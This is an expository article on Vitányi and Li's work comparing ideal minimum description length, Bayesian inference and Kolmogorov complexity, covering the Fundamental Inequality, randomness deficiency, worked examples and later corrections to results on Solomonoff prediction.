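# Vitányi and Li on ideal MDL, Bayesian inference and Kolmogorov complexity

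## What problem does the paper address, and which ideas does it use?

The minimum description length principle (MDL) is a rule for choosing among hypotheses given data. It selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description, in bits, of the hypothesis and the data. Bayesian inference, an older approach, starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises these probabilities as data come in. A Bayesian who wants a single answer chooses the hypothesis that ends up most probable. In *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Vitányi and Li (2000) asked when the two rules choose the same hypothesis.

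Each rule had a gap in its foundations. Bayes's rule needs probabilities assigned before any data are seen, called priors, and usually nobody knows them. Li and Vitányi (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that a single prior probability for the use of a word in written English may not exist, because writers come from different ages and social backgrounds. In many settings, the choice of prior matters little once there is plenty of data. They illustrate this with an example from Richard von Mises, in which someone draws a die from an urn of differently biased dice and throws it repeatedly. After many throws the inferred probability concentrates around the true bias, whatever the prior was, but after only a few it may depend heavily on the prior.

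MDL seems to avoid the difficulty because it requires only short descriptions, but this leaves open why a short description should indicate a good hypothesis. According to Vitányi and Li, the usual justification was "philosophical persuasion". They set out instead to derive the principle from Bayes's rule and to find the conditions under which the derivation holds.

### Bayes's rule as a sum of code lengths

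Let P(H) be the prior probability of a hypothesis H, and Pr(D|H) the probability of the data D if H is true. Bayes's rule gives the probability of H after the data:

Pr(H|D) = Pr(D|H) P(H) / Pr(D)

The denominator is the same for every hypothesis and plays no part in the comparison. Negative logarithms (to base 2 throughout) turn the product into a sum and the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. The most probable hypothesis is therefore the one with the smallest value of

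-log Pr(D|H) - log P(H).

Suppose one hypothesis has prior 1/8 and gives the data probability 1/1,024. The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities add up to 3 + 10 = 13. A second hypothesis has prior 1/2 and gives the data probability 1/16,384, for a total of 1 + 14 = 15. The first total is lower by 2, so the first hypothesis is 2^2 = 4 times as probable as the second, given the data.

These totals are also numbers of bits. In a prefix code no code word is the beginning of another, so a decoder can tell where each word ends. Kraft's inequality limits how short the words can be. If x has a word of length l(x), the sum of 2^-l(x) over all x is at most 1. Conversely, any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality belongs to some prefix code. Probabilities also sum to at most 1, so every distribution P has a prefix code, the Shannon–Fano code, that uses about -log P(x) bits for x.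 Its average length is within one bit of the entropy of P, the lowest average any prefix code can reach.

Under this reading, the Bayesian sum is the length of a two-part code. The first part specifies the hypothesis, and the second describes the data using that hypothesis. A richer hypothesis takes more bits in the first part and usually fewer in the second. Vitányi and Li illustrate this trade-off with n data points, all but one of which lie exactly on a parabola, and polynomials whose coefficients take d bits each. By their count, the parabola needs 5d bits, including those for the stray point. A straight line passes through only two of the points and needs nd bits, as does the polynomial of degree n-1 that passes through them all. The parabola therefore gives the shortest code of the three when n exceeds 5.

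### Shortest programs and the universal distribution

The Shannon–Fano code gives code words that are short on average, but it ignores patterns in individual strings. If all strings of length n are equally probable, a string of n zeros gets as long a code word as a patternless one. Vitányi and Li propose to compress each part of the description as far as any program can.

Vitányi and Li use the prefix form of Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can simulate every other. "Self-delimiting" means that the programs form a prefix code. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest such program when the machine is also given y as input.

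Such a definition seems to depend on the choice of machine, but the invariance theorem limits the dependence. For any machine T there is a constant c, the same for all strings, such that the complexity of a string on the universal machine exceeds its complexity on T by at most c. Li and Vitányi write out the proof for the version of complexity without self-delimiting programs. They number all the machines and have the universal machine read n zeros followed by a one as an instruction to simulate machine number n on the rest of the input. Any program for machine n then works on the universal machine with n + 1 extra bits. It follows that the complexities of a string on any two universal machines differ by at most a constant. The theorem does not guarantee that this constant is small, and for short strings it can be larger than the complexity itself.

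A second, more severe limit is that no program can compute K. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with complexity above a million bits, but that string would then have a short description, which is a contradiction. One can still approximate K(x) from above by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and keeping the shortest one found so far that prints x. The estimate eventually reaches K(x), but no one can know at any stage how much further it will fall.

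The counterpart of complexity in probability is a universal distribution, m. It belongs to the class of distributions that a program can approximate from below and whose total probability is at most 1, which includes every computable distribution. m dominates each member P of this class, meaning that there is a constant c, depending on P, for which c·m(x) is greater than P(x) for every x. Li and Vitányi construct m as a weighted mixture by listing the members of the class and giving the nth the weight 2^-n. For a computable P, the constant can be 2^K(P), where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes P. So m is never far below a simple distribution, though it may be far below a complicated one.

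The coding theorem, due to Leonid Levin, ties the two notions together:

-log m(x) = K(x), up to an additive constant.

It is easy to show that m(x) is at least 2^-K(x), up to a constant factor. If the universal machine is fed fair coin flips, the probability that it outputs x is the sum of 2^-(program length) over all programs for x, and the shortest program alone contributes 2^-K(x). A program can approximate this output distribution from below, so m dominates it, which gives the bound. The reverse bound is harder to prove and uses a prefix code built from successive approximations to m. It shows that if many long programs together give a string a high probability, the string also has a short program.

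Used as a prior in Bayes's rule, m gives simple hypotheses high probability and complex ones low probability. With K in place of both Shannon–Fano lengths, the Bayesian sum becomes ideal MDL: choose the H that minimises

K(H) + K(D|H).

Replacing -log P(H) with K(H) amounts to choosing m as the prior, which anyone without a better prior is free to do. Replacing -log Pr(D|H) with K(D|H) can't be justified in the same way, because the hypothesis itself fixes the probability of the data.

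### Typical data and randomness deficiency

The two lengths for the data can differ greatly. For example, let H be the hypothesis that a coin is fair, and let D be 1,000 heads in a row. The probability of D under H is 2^-1000, so its Shannon–Fano length is 1,000 bits. A program that prints "heads" n times needs at most log n + 2 log log n bits to encode n in self-delimiting form, plus a constant for the rest of the program. For n = 1,000, that is about 17 bits plus the constant.

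The run is odd because it is regular, not because its probability is 2^-1000, which every sequence of 1,000 tosses shares. The Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf made this precise in 1966. A Martin-Löf test for a distribution P gives each string a score. Among strings of any one length, those that score m or more have total probability at most 2^-m. A program must also be able to approximate the scores from below. For fair coin tosses, one such test counts the zeros at the start of a string. Another counts the ones at the start of the sequence formed by the string's odd positions.

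Since a program can list all the tests, one universal test can combine them: it gives x the largest value of "score on test number y, minus y". No single test can detect more than a constant amount of regularity that the universal one misses. Theorem 11 of Vitányi and Li's 1999 preprint gives a formula for a universal test, within a slightly stricter class of tests:

log(m(x)/P(x)), which is -log P(x) - K(x) up to a constant.

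The randomness deficiency of x is the number of bits by which the shortest program for x is shorter than its Shannon–Fano code under P. It measures the regularity in x that P does not capture. A string with deficiency at or below zero is Martin-Löf random with respect to P, or typical of P.

The thousand heads have a deficiency of at least 983 bits, minus a constant that depends on the machine. A deficiency that large almost never occurs by chance. The average of 2^deficiency under P is the sum of m(x) over all x, which is at most 1. So by Markov's inequality, a deficiency of k bits or more has probability at most 2^-k. For nearly all sequences of 1,000 fair tosses, no program is appreciably shorter than the sequence itself, and the two code lengths agree closely.

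For finite strings, typicality is a matter of degree. Vitányi and Li point out that it would make no sense to call a string random and the same string with its first bit flipped non-random. They define a looser standard, weak randomness, which allows a deficiency of up to log n bits in a string of length n. A string drawn from P meets this standard with probability greater than 1 - 1/n. At n = 1,000 the limit is about 10 bits, so the run of heads still fails unless the machine's constant is enormous.

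Typicality determines whether the second half of the replacement is legitimate. The paper's central result, the Fundamental Inequality, bounds the gap between the Bayesian sum and the ideal MDL sum when the data are typical of the hypothesis and the hypothesis is typical of the prior.

### How the idea developed

Ray Solomonoff arrived at the notion of complexity through his work on induction. In 1964 he proposed a universal prior to replace the unknown prior in Bayes's rule, and he later proved that predictions from it converge quickly to the correct probabilities. Andrei Kolmogorov (1965) and Gregory Chaitin (1969) reached the same notion independently.

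The statistical line began separately in 1968, when Chris Wallace and David Boulton, unaware of Solomonoff's work, published a classification method that grew into the minimum message length principle (MML). MML also minimises the length of a two-part message but uses explicit priors. Kolmogorov described a two-part scheme with finite sets as hypotheses at a conference in Tallinn in 1973. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), a history of that work, dates Wallace and Boulton's method earlier. Jorma Rissanen coined the name MDL in 1978 in *Modeling by the Shortest Data Description*. Vitányi and Li trace his inspiration to Solomonoff.

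Li and Vitányi first stated the ideal version at a conference in 1989, in the paper that became their 1992 article. They argued that many methods of induction, including Rissanen's, are computable approximations to Solomonoff's. *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* received the manuscript of Vitányi and Li's later paper in November 1996, the preprint is from January 1999, and the article appeared in March 2000. The preprint and article differ in some content and in theorem numbering.

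### Ideal and practical MDL

Statisticians who use MDL use a practical version instead of ideal MDL. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives two reasons. No program can find the shortest program for every data set, and with the small samples common in practice, the choice of hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of the programming language. Practical MDL therefore replaces the general-purpose language with a restricted code whose shortest descriptions a computer can find.

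In the original two-part version, the statistician picks a code that gives each hypothesis a length L(H). When hypotheses are probabilistic, Grünwald sees only one reasonable code length for the data, the Shannon–Fano length -log Pr(D|H). The sum of the two lengths is the Bayesian sum for a prior proportional to 2^-L(H), so this version of MDL, unlike ideal MDL, cannot differ from Bayes on the run of heads. Its weakness is that L(H) depends on the code chosen. The same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, and Grünwald warns that the procedure may become arbitrary.

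Later work mostly moved away from two-part codes. In Grünwald and Roos's (2019) overview, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, MDL gives each model (a whole family of distributions) a single distribution that assigns any data set nearly as much probability as the family's best-fitting member does. If the models are weighted uniformly, MDL selects the one whose distribution gives the data the shortest code length. Grünwald and Roos also call these distributions "universal", but only relative to one family, so their universality is much narrower than that of m. They list ideal MDL, citing Vitányi and Li, among the "precursors/alternatives" to their subject, and explain the whole theory without requiring any knowledge of data compression. Even with computable codes, minimising code length exactly can be intractable in practice, so *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (2026) develops a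 theory of approximate minimisation.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes MDL as "a practical approximation of Kolmogorov complexity". No computable code can beat the Kolmogorov complexity K by more than a constant, but its code lengths can be much longer than K. One example is the normalised maximum likelihood code, which Grünwald and Roos treat as perhaps the most fundamental, for the family of all coins, fair or biased. Given the number of tosses, this code describes 1,000 heads in a little over 5 bits, because the family includes a coin that always lands heads. It needs about 1,005 bits for 1,000 tosses that alternate strictly between heads and tails, because the best-fitting coin is the fair one, even though a program for that sequence is about as short as one for the run of heads.

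## When do ideal MDL and Bayesian inference choose the same hypothesis?

The comparison is simplest when every hypothesis is a finite set of strings, all equally probable if the hypothesis is true. If a set H contains the data D and has |H| members, then Pr(D|H) is 1/|H|. The Shannon–Fano length of the data is then log |H|, the number of bits needed to give D's position in a list of H's members. With the universal distribution m as the prior, Bayesian inference minimises K(H) + log |H|, while ideal MDL minimises K(H) + K(D|H). The equalities and inequalities that follow hold only up to an additive constant.

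### Finite sets as hypotheses

Kolmogorov's 1973 scheme used finite sets as hypotheses. A set H containing the data D is a sufficient statistic if K(H) + log |H| equals K(D), so that a two-part description of the data is no longer than the shortest one-part description. The least complex such set is the minimal sufficient statistic. It captures the regularity in the data, and the position of D in a list of the set's elements specifies the accidental detail that remains.

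Theorem 1 of Vitányi and Li's preprint states that Bayes's rule with prior m, ideal MDL and the minimal sufficient statistic all select the same set. Several sets can tie, so the theorem concerns the least complex of them, a condition that the journal version makes more explicit. The proof for Bayes's rule is short. A two-part description is one way to produce D, so K(H) + log |H| cannot be less than K(D). The set containing only D attains this minimum, because its complexity is K(D) and the logarithm of its size is zero. The sets that minimize the sum, as Bayes's rule requires, are therefore exactly the ones that qualify under Kolmogorov's scheme.

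The equivalence is less secure for ideal MDL. Take a string of 1,000 bits with 253 ones and no other regularity. Suppose also that 253 cannot be described in fewer than the 10 bits needed to pick it out of the 1,001 possible counts. There are about 2^811 strings with 253 ones. The table compares three sets that contain the string. It gives lengths in bits, ignores constants, and treats the string's length as known.

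| Set | Program for the set | Shannon–Fano length of D | Program for D, given the set | Bayesian sum | Ideal MDL sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 bits | 0 | 1,000 | 821 | 1,000 | 821 |
| Strings with 253 ones | 10 | 811 | 811 | 821 | 821 |
| D alone | 821 | 0 | 0 | 821 | 821 |

Under Bayes's rule, the set of strings with 253 ones ties with the set containing only D. The former is less complex and is the minimal sufficient statistic. Under ideal MDL, both also tie with the set of all strings, which is the least complex of the three but gives no information about D. The proof in the preprint shows that the minimal sufficient statistic is among the minimisers of ideal MDL, but choosing the least complex minimiser does not single it out. Singling it out also requires D to be typical of the set. D has a randomness deficiency of 179 bits relative to the set of all strings,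 so this condition excludes that set.

Typicality is not enough by itself either. Vitányi points out in *Meaningful Information* that every string is typical of the set that contains only that string. Selecting the set of strings with 253 ones requires both typicality and the preference for low complexity.

### The Fundamental Inequality

Most scientific hypotheses give some outcomes more probability than others. For these, Vitányi and Li define a generalised minimal sufficient statistic, in which -log Pr(D|H) replaces log |H|. Theorem 2 of the preprint shows that Bayes's rule with prior m still selects it, provided that every possible data set has probability 1 under some hypothesis in the class. Theorem 3, the Fundamental Inequality, gives the extra conditions that ideal MDL needs. It assumes that the prior P and the probabilities Pr(D|H) are both computable.

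The proof treats the data and the hypothesis separately. If D is typical of H, its randomness deficiency is at most zero, which means that -log Pr(D|H) is at most K(D|H). A bound in the other direction comes from the fact that m dominates every computable distribution. Let K(Pr(·|H)) be the length of the shortest program for the distribution that H gives to the data. Then m(D|H) is at least 2^-K(Pr(·|H)) times Pr(D|H). Taking logarithms gives

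K(D|H) - K(Pr(·|H)) ≤ -log Pr(D|H) ≤ K(D|H).

The same two steps apply to the hypothesis. If H is typical of the prior P, then

K(H) - K(P) ≤ -log P(H) ≤ K(H).

Adding the two lines gives the Fundamental Inequality:

K(D|H) + K(H) - α ≤ -log Pr(D|H) - log P(H) ≤ K(D|H) + K(H),

where α = K(Pr(·|H)) + K(P). The Bayesian sum is therefore at most α bits below the ideal MDL sum and never above it. The theorem also has a converse: if the two sums are equal up to a constant, then D is typical of H and H is typical of P.

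A hypothesis can be atypical of a prior, just as data can be atypical of a hypothesis. Vitányi and Li give the example of a uniform prior over 2^n hypotheses, each coded as a string of n bits. For large n, the hypothesis coded as n zeros is atypical for the same reason as the run of heads, while one picked by n tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly be typical.

If the prior P is the universal prior m, every hypothesis passes the randomness test, because the deficiency log(m(H)/P(H)) is log 1 = 0 for every H. The universal prior already gives each hypothesis as much probability as its simplicity warrants. This follows from the definition of m alone, so it is not evidence that simple hypotheses are more often true.

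The proof of Theorem 2 contains a tighter bound on K(D|H) than the one used in the Fundamental Inequality. A program that receives H as input can compute the distribution Pr(·|H), construct its Shannon–Fano code and decode D. The instructions are the same for every hypothesis, so K(D|H) exceeds -log Pr(D|H) by at most a constant. This makes the term K(Pr(·|H)) in α unnecessary, although it can be as large as K(H). With m as the prior, the coding theorem replaces K(P) with a constant as well. The gap between the Bayesian sum and the ideal MDL sum is then the randomness deficiency of D relative to H, up to a constant.

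### How close is the agreement?

Vitányi and Li call a hypothesis admissible if it is typical of the prior and the data are typical of it. Their main theorem, Theorem 4 in the preprint and Theorem 6 in the journal version, compares the best admissible hypothesis under each rule. Call the Bayesian choice H_bayes and the ideal MDL choice H_mdl. Then

2^-α ≤ Pr(H_mdl|D) / Pr(H_bayes|D) ≤ 1.

By the Fundamental Inequality, the Bayesian sum of H_mdl is at most its ideal MDL sum. That is at most the ideal MDL sum of H_bayes, since H_mdl minimises the ideal MDL sum, and the ideal MDL sum of H_bayes is at most α bits above its Bayesian sum. The Bayesian sum of H_mdl therefore exceeds that of H_bayes by at most α bits, where α is the value for H_bayes, a detail the theorem doesn't specify. The same reasoning shows that the ideal MDL sum of H_bayes exceeds that of H_mdl by at most α bits. The preprint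 prints this difference with the opposite sign, and so do Li and Vitányi (1997) in *Hypothesis Identification by Minimum Description Length*, a section of their textbook. This must be a slip, because H_mdl has the smaller ideal MDL sum by definition.

The preprint describes the two choices as "roughly equal", but the bound permits a large difference in probability. If α is 30 bits, the ideal MDL choice may be only about a billionth as probable as the Bayesian one. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time takes about 1,000 tosses, on average, to produce that much evidence against the hypothesis that it is fair. Thirty bits is also small for α, since it is less than four characters of ordinary computer text and has to cover programs for two distributions. The theorem also doesn't restrict the content of the hypotheses, and two quite different ones can have similar scores.

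The tighter bound helps with complex hypotheses because the gap no longer grows with K(H). It still leaves a constant that depends on the universal machine and is not guaranteed to be below 30 bits. For a small data set, the agreement may therefore mean little. As the data grow, the constant becomes small compared with the total code length.

The journal version adds a result that agreement has probability tending to one. One would expect this from weak randomness, the preprint's looser standard of typicality, because a string of length n fails it with probability below 1/n. If a hypothesis of length n is drawn from P and then generates n bits of data, the chance that either fails is below 2/n, or 0.2% for n = 1,000. Under this looser standard, α may grow by a term of order log n. The calculation assumes that the hypothesis came from P, which nobody can check in most applications. It also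 concerns only the hypothesis that generated the data, whereas ideal MDL searches every hypothesis in the class, including many for which the data are atypical.

### What happens without the restriction?

In Example 3 of their preprint, Vitányi and Li show that ideal MDL and Bayes's rule can choose different hypotheses when every outcome is the same. The data are n zeros, for example 1,000 tails in a row. The two hypotheses, that the coin is fair (p = 1/2) and that it is biased (p ≠ 1/2), each have prior probability 1/2. Under the fair-coin hypothesis, the 1,000 tails have a Shannon–Fano length of 1,000 bits. Under the biased-coin hypothesis, Vitányi and Li take the probability of the data to be 1, which gives a length of zero, so Bayes's rule selects the biased coin.

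A probability of 1 is too high for the hypothesis that p ≠ 1/2. Only a coin that always lands tails gives the data that probability, and no single distribution could give probability 1 both to 1,000 tails and to 1,000 heads. The hypothesis assigns a probability to the data only once someone specifies how probable each value of p is. If all values are equally probable, a run of n tails has probability 1/(n + 1), which is 1/1,001 here, or about 10 bits. Including one bit for each prior, the Bayesian sums are then 1,001 bits for the fair coin and about 11 for the biased one, so Bayes's rule still selects the biased coin.

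Ideal MDL gives a tie because both hypotheses take only a constant number of bits to state, and the shortest program for 1,000 tails has about the same length whichever hypothesis it receives as input. Vitányi and Li remark that this "intuitively seems incorrect". Restricting the choice to admissible hypotheses rules out the fair coin, for which the run is highly atypical, and ideal MDL then chooses the same hypothesis as Bayesian inference.

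Larger classes of hypotheses cause a more general problem. Suppose a class contains a trivial hypothesis, which takes no bits to state and leaves D to be described in full, and another that merely restates D. Their ideal MDL sums are 0 + K(D) and K(D) + 0. No hypothesis can have a lower sum, so both are optimal whatever the data are. This is explained by an identity in Li and Vitányi's textbook, which states that K(H) + K(D|H) equals K(D) + K(H|D) up to a logarithmic term. K(D) is the same for every hypothesis, so ideal MDL in effect minimises K(H|D) and favours whichever hypothesis is easiest to compute from the data, even if it explains nothing.

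According to the textbook, neither the trivial hypothesis nor the restatement is admissible. This is right for the trivial hypothesis unless the data are incompressible, in which case the trivial hypothesis is the correct choice. It is wrong for the restatement as defined in the preprint. The restatement gives D probability 1, so D is typical of it, and when the prior is m, the restatement is also typical of the prior. Only the preference for the least complex minimiser rules it out, as in the table above.

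The theorem therefore depends largely on the restriction. With prior m, the two rules differ only in whether they measure the data by K(D|H) or by -log Pr(D|H), and the restriction admits only hypotheses for which these measures agree. Bayesian inference does not need the restriction to avoid choosing the fair coin in Example 3, because the atypical data already have a Shannon–Fano code length of 1,000 bits under that hypothesis.

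Vitányi and Li also warn against a variant of MDL that counts only the bits needed to state a hypothesis and list its exceptions. Someone who used this variant to learn English grammar from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which contains only correct examples, would choose a grammar that permits every string of letters, because it takes almost no bits to state and has no exceptions. Ordinary MDL avoids this result because it also counts the bits needed to describe the examples using the grammar, and a grammar that permits everything doesn't shorten that description.

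### False simple hypotheses and overfitting

Because of the restriction to typical data, ideal MDL can select a false hypothesis when the true one produces atypical data. If a fair coin lands tails 1,000 times in a row, ideal MDL restricted to admissible hypotheses selects the hypothesis that the coin always lands tails. Vitányi and Li say that Bayes's rule can select the fair coin "with an appropriate prior", but that prior would have to favour the fair coin by more than 2^1000 to 1. They conclude more generally that ideal MDL may select a "false simple" hypothesis instead of a complex true one. If data fit a complex hypothesis perfectly, ideal MDL may treat them as measurements of something simpler, with errors.

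In the preprint, Vitányi and Li also suggest that their analysis explains why Bayesian inference tends to overfit in practice and MDL does not. To overfit is to mistake noise for a pattern. Their textbook illustrates the idea with points sampled from a quadratic curve with Gaussian measurement errors. A polynomial of degree n - 1 can pass through all n points exactly. But if it were the true curve, measurement errors would almost certainly have moved the points off it, so a perfect fit is atypical. The interpolating polynomial is therefore inadmissible, while the quadratic is admissible.

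Whether a Bayesian would choose the interpolating polynomial depends on the prior. Suppose there are 100 points and each coefficient takes 10 bits, with no shorter description available. A perfect fit saves about 0.72 bits per point on average compared with the true quadratic, or 72 bits in all. If the prior gives every polynomial the same probability, the Bayesian chooses the perfect fit because of this saving, and so overfits. Under prior m, the interpolating polynomial takes 1,000 bits and the quadratic 30, so the Bayesian chooses the quadratic, which is ahead by about 900 bits even after the 72-bit saving is subtracted. Ideal MDL without the restriction would not reliably select the quadratic, because a short program can compute the interpolating polynomial from the data. The contrast in the preprint is thus mostly between a rule that checks for typicality and a Bayesian with a poor prior.

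Later work on practical methods doesn't support a general contrast either. In *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford (2007) studied forms of Bayesian and MDL inference that are often used for classification. They constructed a misspecified learning problem, meaning one where none of the available models is true, in which the error rates of both methods stay above the lowest achievable rate by a fixed margin, however much data there is. The result concerns computable codes, so it doesn't contradict any theorem about ideal MDL, but it shows that choosing short descriptions does not in itself protect a practical method from a failure that Bayesian methods share.

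### Model fit for every data set

Vitányi and Li's guarantees depend on the data being typical. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions with an Application to the Foundations of Model Selection* (final version 2004), Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved a result that holds for every string. They returned to finite sets, considering only those that contain the data and have complexity of at most k bits. Among these, one can look for the smallest set, the set with the shortest two-part code K(H) + log |H|, or the set that fits the data best, meaning the one with the lowest randomness deficiency. The structure functions give the best value of each quantity for every k.

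A program for the set H followed by a program for D given H is a program for D, so K(D) is at most K(H) + K(D|H). The deficiency, log |H| - K(D|H), is therefore at most K(H) + log |H| - K(D), the number of bits by which the two-part code exceeds the shortest program for D. This means that a two-part code as short as K(D) guarantees a good fit. When the limit k is too tight for any code to come near K(D), this bound alone doesn't show that shortening the code improves the fit. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that, up to logarithmic terms, the lowest deficiency within the limit equals the excess length of the shortest two-part code within the limit. A set that gives the shortest code also gives the best fit, but a set with the best fit need not give the shortest code.

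The second part of this code is the Shannon–Fano length, log |H|, not K(D|H). The theorem thus supports minimising the same sum as a Bayesian with prior m, which avoids the ties that occur in ideal MDL. The theorem also extends to computable probability distributions, again up to logarithmic terms. A program can approach the shortest code from above, but Vereshchagin and Vitányi showed that no program can steadily approximate the lowest deficiency from above or below. One can therefore approach the best-fitting model without being able to tell how well it fits.

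The best fit within the limit may still be poor. Vereshchagin and Vitányi also showed that the lowest deficiency can follow practically any decreasing curve as k increases, so for some strings no simple set fits well. In the extreme cases that Vitányi describes, the simplest adequate explanation of a string is the string itself. Kolmogorov questioned whether complex strings of this kind, which no simple random process would typically produce, occur in nature.

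## Does the shortest program also give the best prediction?

Choosing a hypothesis and predicting the next observation are different tasks, and the best hypothesis doesn't always give the best prediction. Vitányi and Li illustrate this with a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3. Suppose that, on the evidence so far, the bias is 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 with probability 1/3. The more probable hypothesis puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 1/3. But the best prediction is the average over both hypotheses:

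(2/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 4/9.

The averaged prediction, 4/9, matches neither hypothesis. Its expected squared difference from the coin's true bias is 2/81, compared with 1/27 for a prediction of 1/3, so averaging cuts the error by a third. Averaging makes no difference to someone who only has to call heads or tails, because both predictions favour tails.

Ideal MDL and Bayesian inference agree on hypotheses, but this does not settle whether compression is good for prediction. Vitányi and Li analysed that question at Solomonoff's suggestion and concluded that compression almost always gives optimal predictions. Later work found errors in part of their analysis.

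### Predicting with a mixture of all programs

Solomonoff induction extends the averaging in the coin example to every hypothesis that a program can express. A source μ produces an endless binary sequence, and the data so far are its opening string x. The probability that the sequence starts with x is μ(x), and the probability that y comes next is μ(y|x) = μ(xy)/μ(x). A forecaster who doesn't know μ uses the universal semimeasure M instead.

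M is the counterpart of m for growing sequences. M(x) is the probability that the output of a universal monotone machine begins with x when its input is a series of fair coin flips. A monotone machine is a computer that writes its output from left to right and never erases any of it. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). M is therefore a semimeasure rather than a probability measure.

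Up to a constant factor, M is also a weighted sum of all the semimeasures ν that a program can approximate from below, with initial weights of 2^-K(ν). As data arrive, Bayes's rule raises the weights of the semimeasures that predicted the data well, and M's prediction is the newly weighted average of all the semimeasures' predictions. Vitányi and Li give the example of a sequence that alternates the digits of π with random decimal digits. M's predictions approach certainty for the digits of π and a probability of 1/10 for each possible value of a random digit.

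Solomonoff proved a bound on the total error. Let S_n be the expected squared difference, at step n, between the probabilities that M and μ give to a zero. For any computable source μ,

S_1 + S_2 + S_3 + ... ≤ (ln 2) K(μ)/2,

up to an additive constant that depends on the choice of M. The bound follows from the fact that M dominates μ. Since M(x) is at least about 2^-K(μ) times μ(x), the code length -log M(x) exceeds -log μ(x) by at most about K(μ) bits, however long x becomes. The expected excess is a sum with one term for each step, and the term for step n is at least 2S_n when measured in natural logarithms. Multiplying K(μ) by ln 2 converts it to the same units, and dividing by 2 gives the bound.

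For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 347. The expected number of steps at which M's prediction is wrong by 0.1 or more is then at most about 35,000 in an infinite sequence. The bound doesn't show when these errors occur. The preprint adds that S_n must fall faster than 1/n, but this doesn't follow from a finite sum, and a source that produces only zeros is a counterexample. Hutter and Muchnik (2006) point out in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* that, for this source, M gives a one at step n a probability of 2^-K(n), up to a constant factor. When n is a large power of two, K(n) is so small that even the square of this probability is far above 1/n.

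### On which sequences do M's predictions converge?

Solomonoff's bound implies that M's predictions converge to those of μ with probability one, but it doesn't identify the sequences on which they do. Vitányi and Li tried to identify them in Theorem 7 of the preprint (Theorem 10 in the journal version). It states that M(y|x)/μ(y|x) tends to 1 as x grows and the length of y stays fixed, on exactly the μ-random sequences. An infinite sequence is either μ-random or not, and it is μ-random if M(x)/μ(x) stays bounded over all its initial segments x.

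The proof uses a standard convergence theorem from probability theory to show that M(x)/μ(x) converges with probability one. Once the ratio is close to its limit, a few more bits barely change it, so M and μ must give those bits nearly the same probability. Vitányi and Li then treat the sequences on which the ratio converges as the μ-random ones. But randomness requires only that the ratio stay bounded, and a ratio that swings forever between 1/2 and 1 is bounded but does not converge.

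Hutter asked in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal a Priori Probability* (2003) whether the textbook version of this result was true. In *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* (2004), Hutter and Muchnik said the proof was wrong and constructed a universal semimeasure for which the result is false. The data in their counterexample come from a fair coin, so every string of n bits has probability 2^-n.

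They start from any universal M and build a sequence α one bit at a time. The nth bit is 0 if M gives the string extended by 0 a probability of at most 2^-n, and 1 otherwise. M therefore never gives the first n bits of α a probability above 2^-n, so α is random. Next they define a semimeasure ν that spreads the fair-coin probability over the sequences that come before α in dictionary order and gives none to those after it. As a program improves its estimate of M from below, its estimate of α only moves later in the order, so the program can approximate ν from below too.

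Whenever the next bit of α is 0, all sequences that have a 1 there come after α. ν therefore predicts the 0 with certainty, although the true probability of a 0 is 1/2. Hutter and Muchnik mix the two semimeasures, for example with weight 8/9 on ν and 1/9 on M. The mixture is universal because it contains M. But wherever α continues with 0 and then 1, the mixture gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3. In a random sequence this happens at about a quarter of positions, so the predictions never converge to 1/2. In a second proof, Hutter and Muchnik show that mixing in even a tiny amount can destroy convergence, though this proof doesn't establish whether the original semimeasure or the altered one fails.

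This is consistent with Solomonoff's result, since α is a single sequence with probability zero. The converse part of the theorem, that convergence occurs only on random sequences, is also false. Hutter and Muchnik showed that for every universal semimeasure there are computable sources and non-random sequences on which the ratio of the predictions for the next bit tends to 1.

The construction left open whether a better choice of M would avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture*, proved that every universal mixture fails to converge on some sequence that is random for a fair coin. A simpler version of their argument uses a semimeasure that copies M along α but gives no probability to a 1 wherever α has a 0. A program can approximate this semimeasure from below, so it is already part of the mixture. It loses some probability at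 each zero of α, so M's probabilities for 0 and 1 there add up to less than 1 by at least a fixed amount and can't both approach 1/2.

Lattimore and Hutter left open the case of universal semimeasures that are not mixtures. They also cite a proof that every universal semimeasure converges on the 2-random sequences, which meet a stricter standard of randomness. Saarinen's master's thesis, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025), extends the failures from fair coins to any computable source whose probabilities for the next bit stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

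One can avoid these failures by giving up universality. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a narrower mixture, W, that converges on every random sequence for every computable source. Its components are either true probability measures or assign zero probability to long strings, so the components that could prevent convergence drop out as the data grow. No one had found a rate of convergence for W on individual sequences when Lattimore and Hutter wrote.

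A forecaster who uses M loses little, because the sequences on which it fails have total probability zero. But because of these failures, the typical sequences are not exactly the ones on which prediction with M works. Vitányi and Li count this kind of exactness among the advantages of their treatment of ideal MDL.

### Predicting with the shortest program

M(x) includes a contribution from every program whose output begins with x. The monotone complexity Km(x) is the length of the shortest such program, so it is never less than -log M(x). Levin conjectured that the two are equal up to a constant. Péter Gács showed that the gap can grow without limit, though very slowly. On a random sequence, however, the gap stays below a constant that depends on the sequence.

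Vitányi and Li state in Theorem 8 of the preprint (Theorem 11 of the journal version) that on a μ-random sequence -log μ(y|x) equals Km(xy) - Km(x) up to an additive constant. Corollary 2 states that, with probability tending to one, the most probable y of a given length is the one that minimises Km(xy) - Km(x). If so, one could predict by looking for the continuation that adds least to the length of the shortest program.

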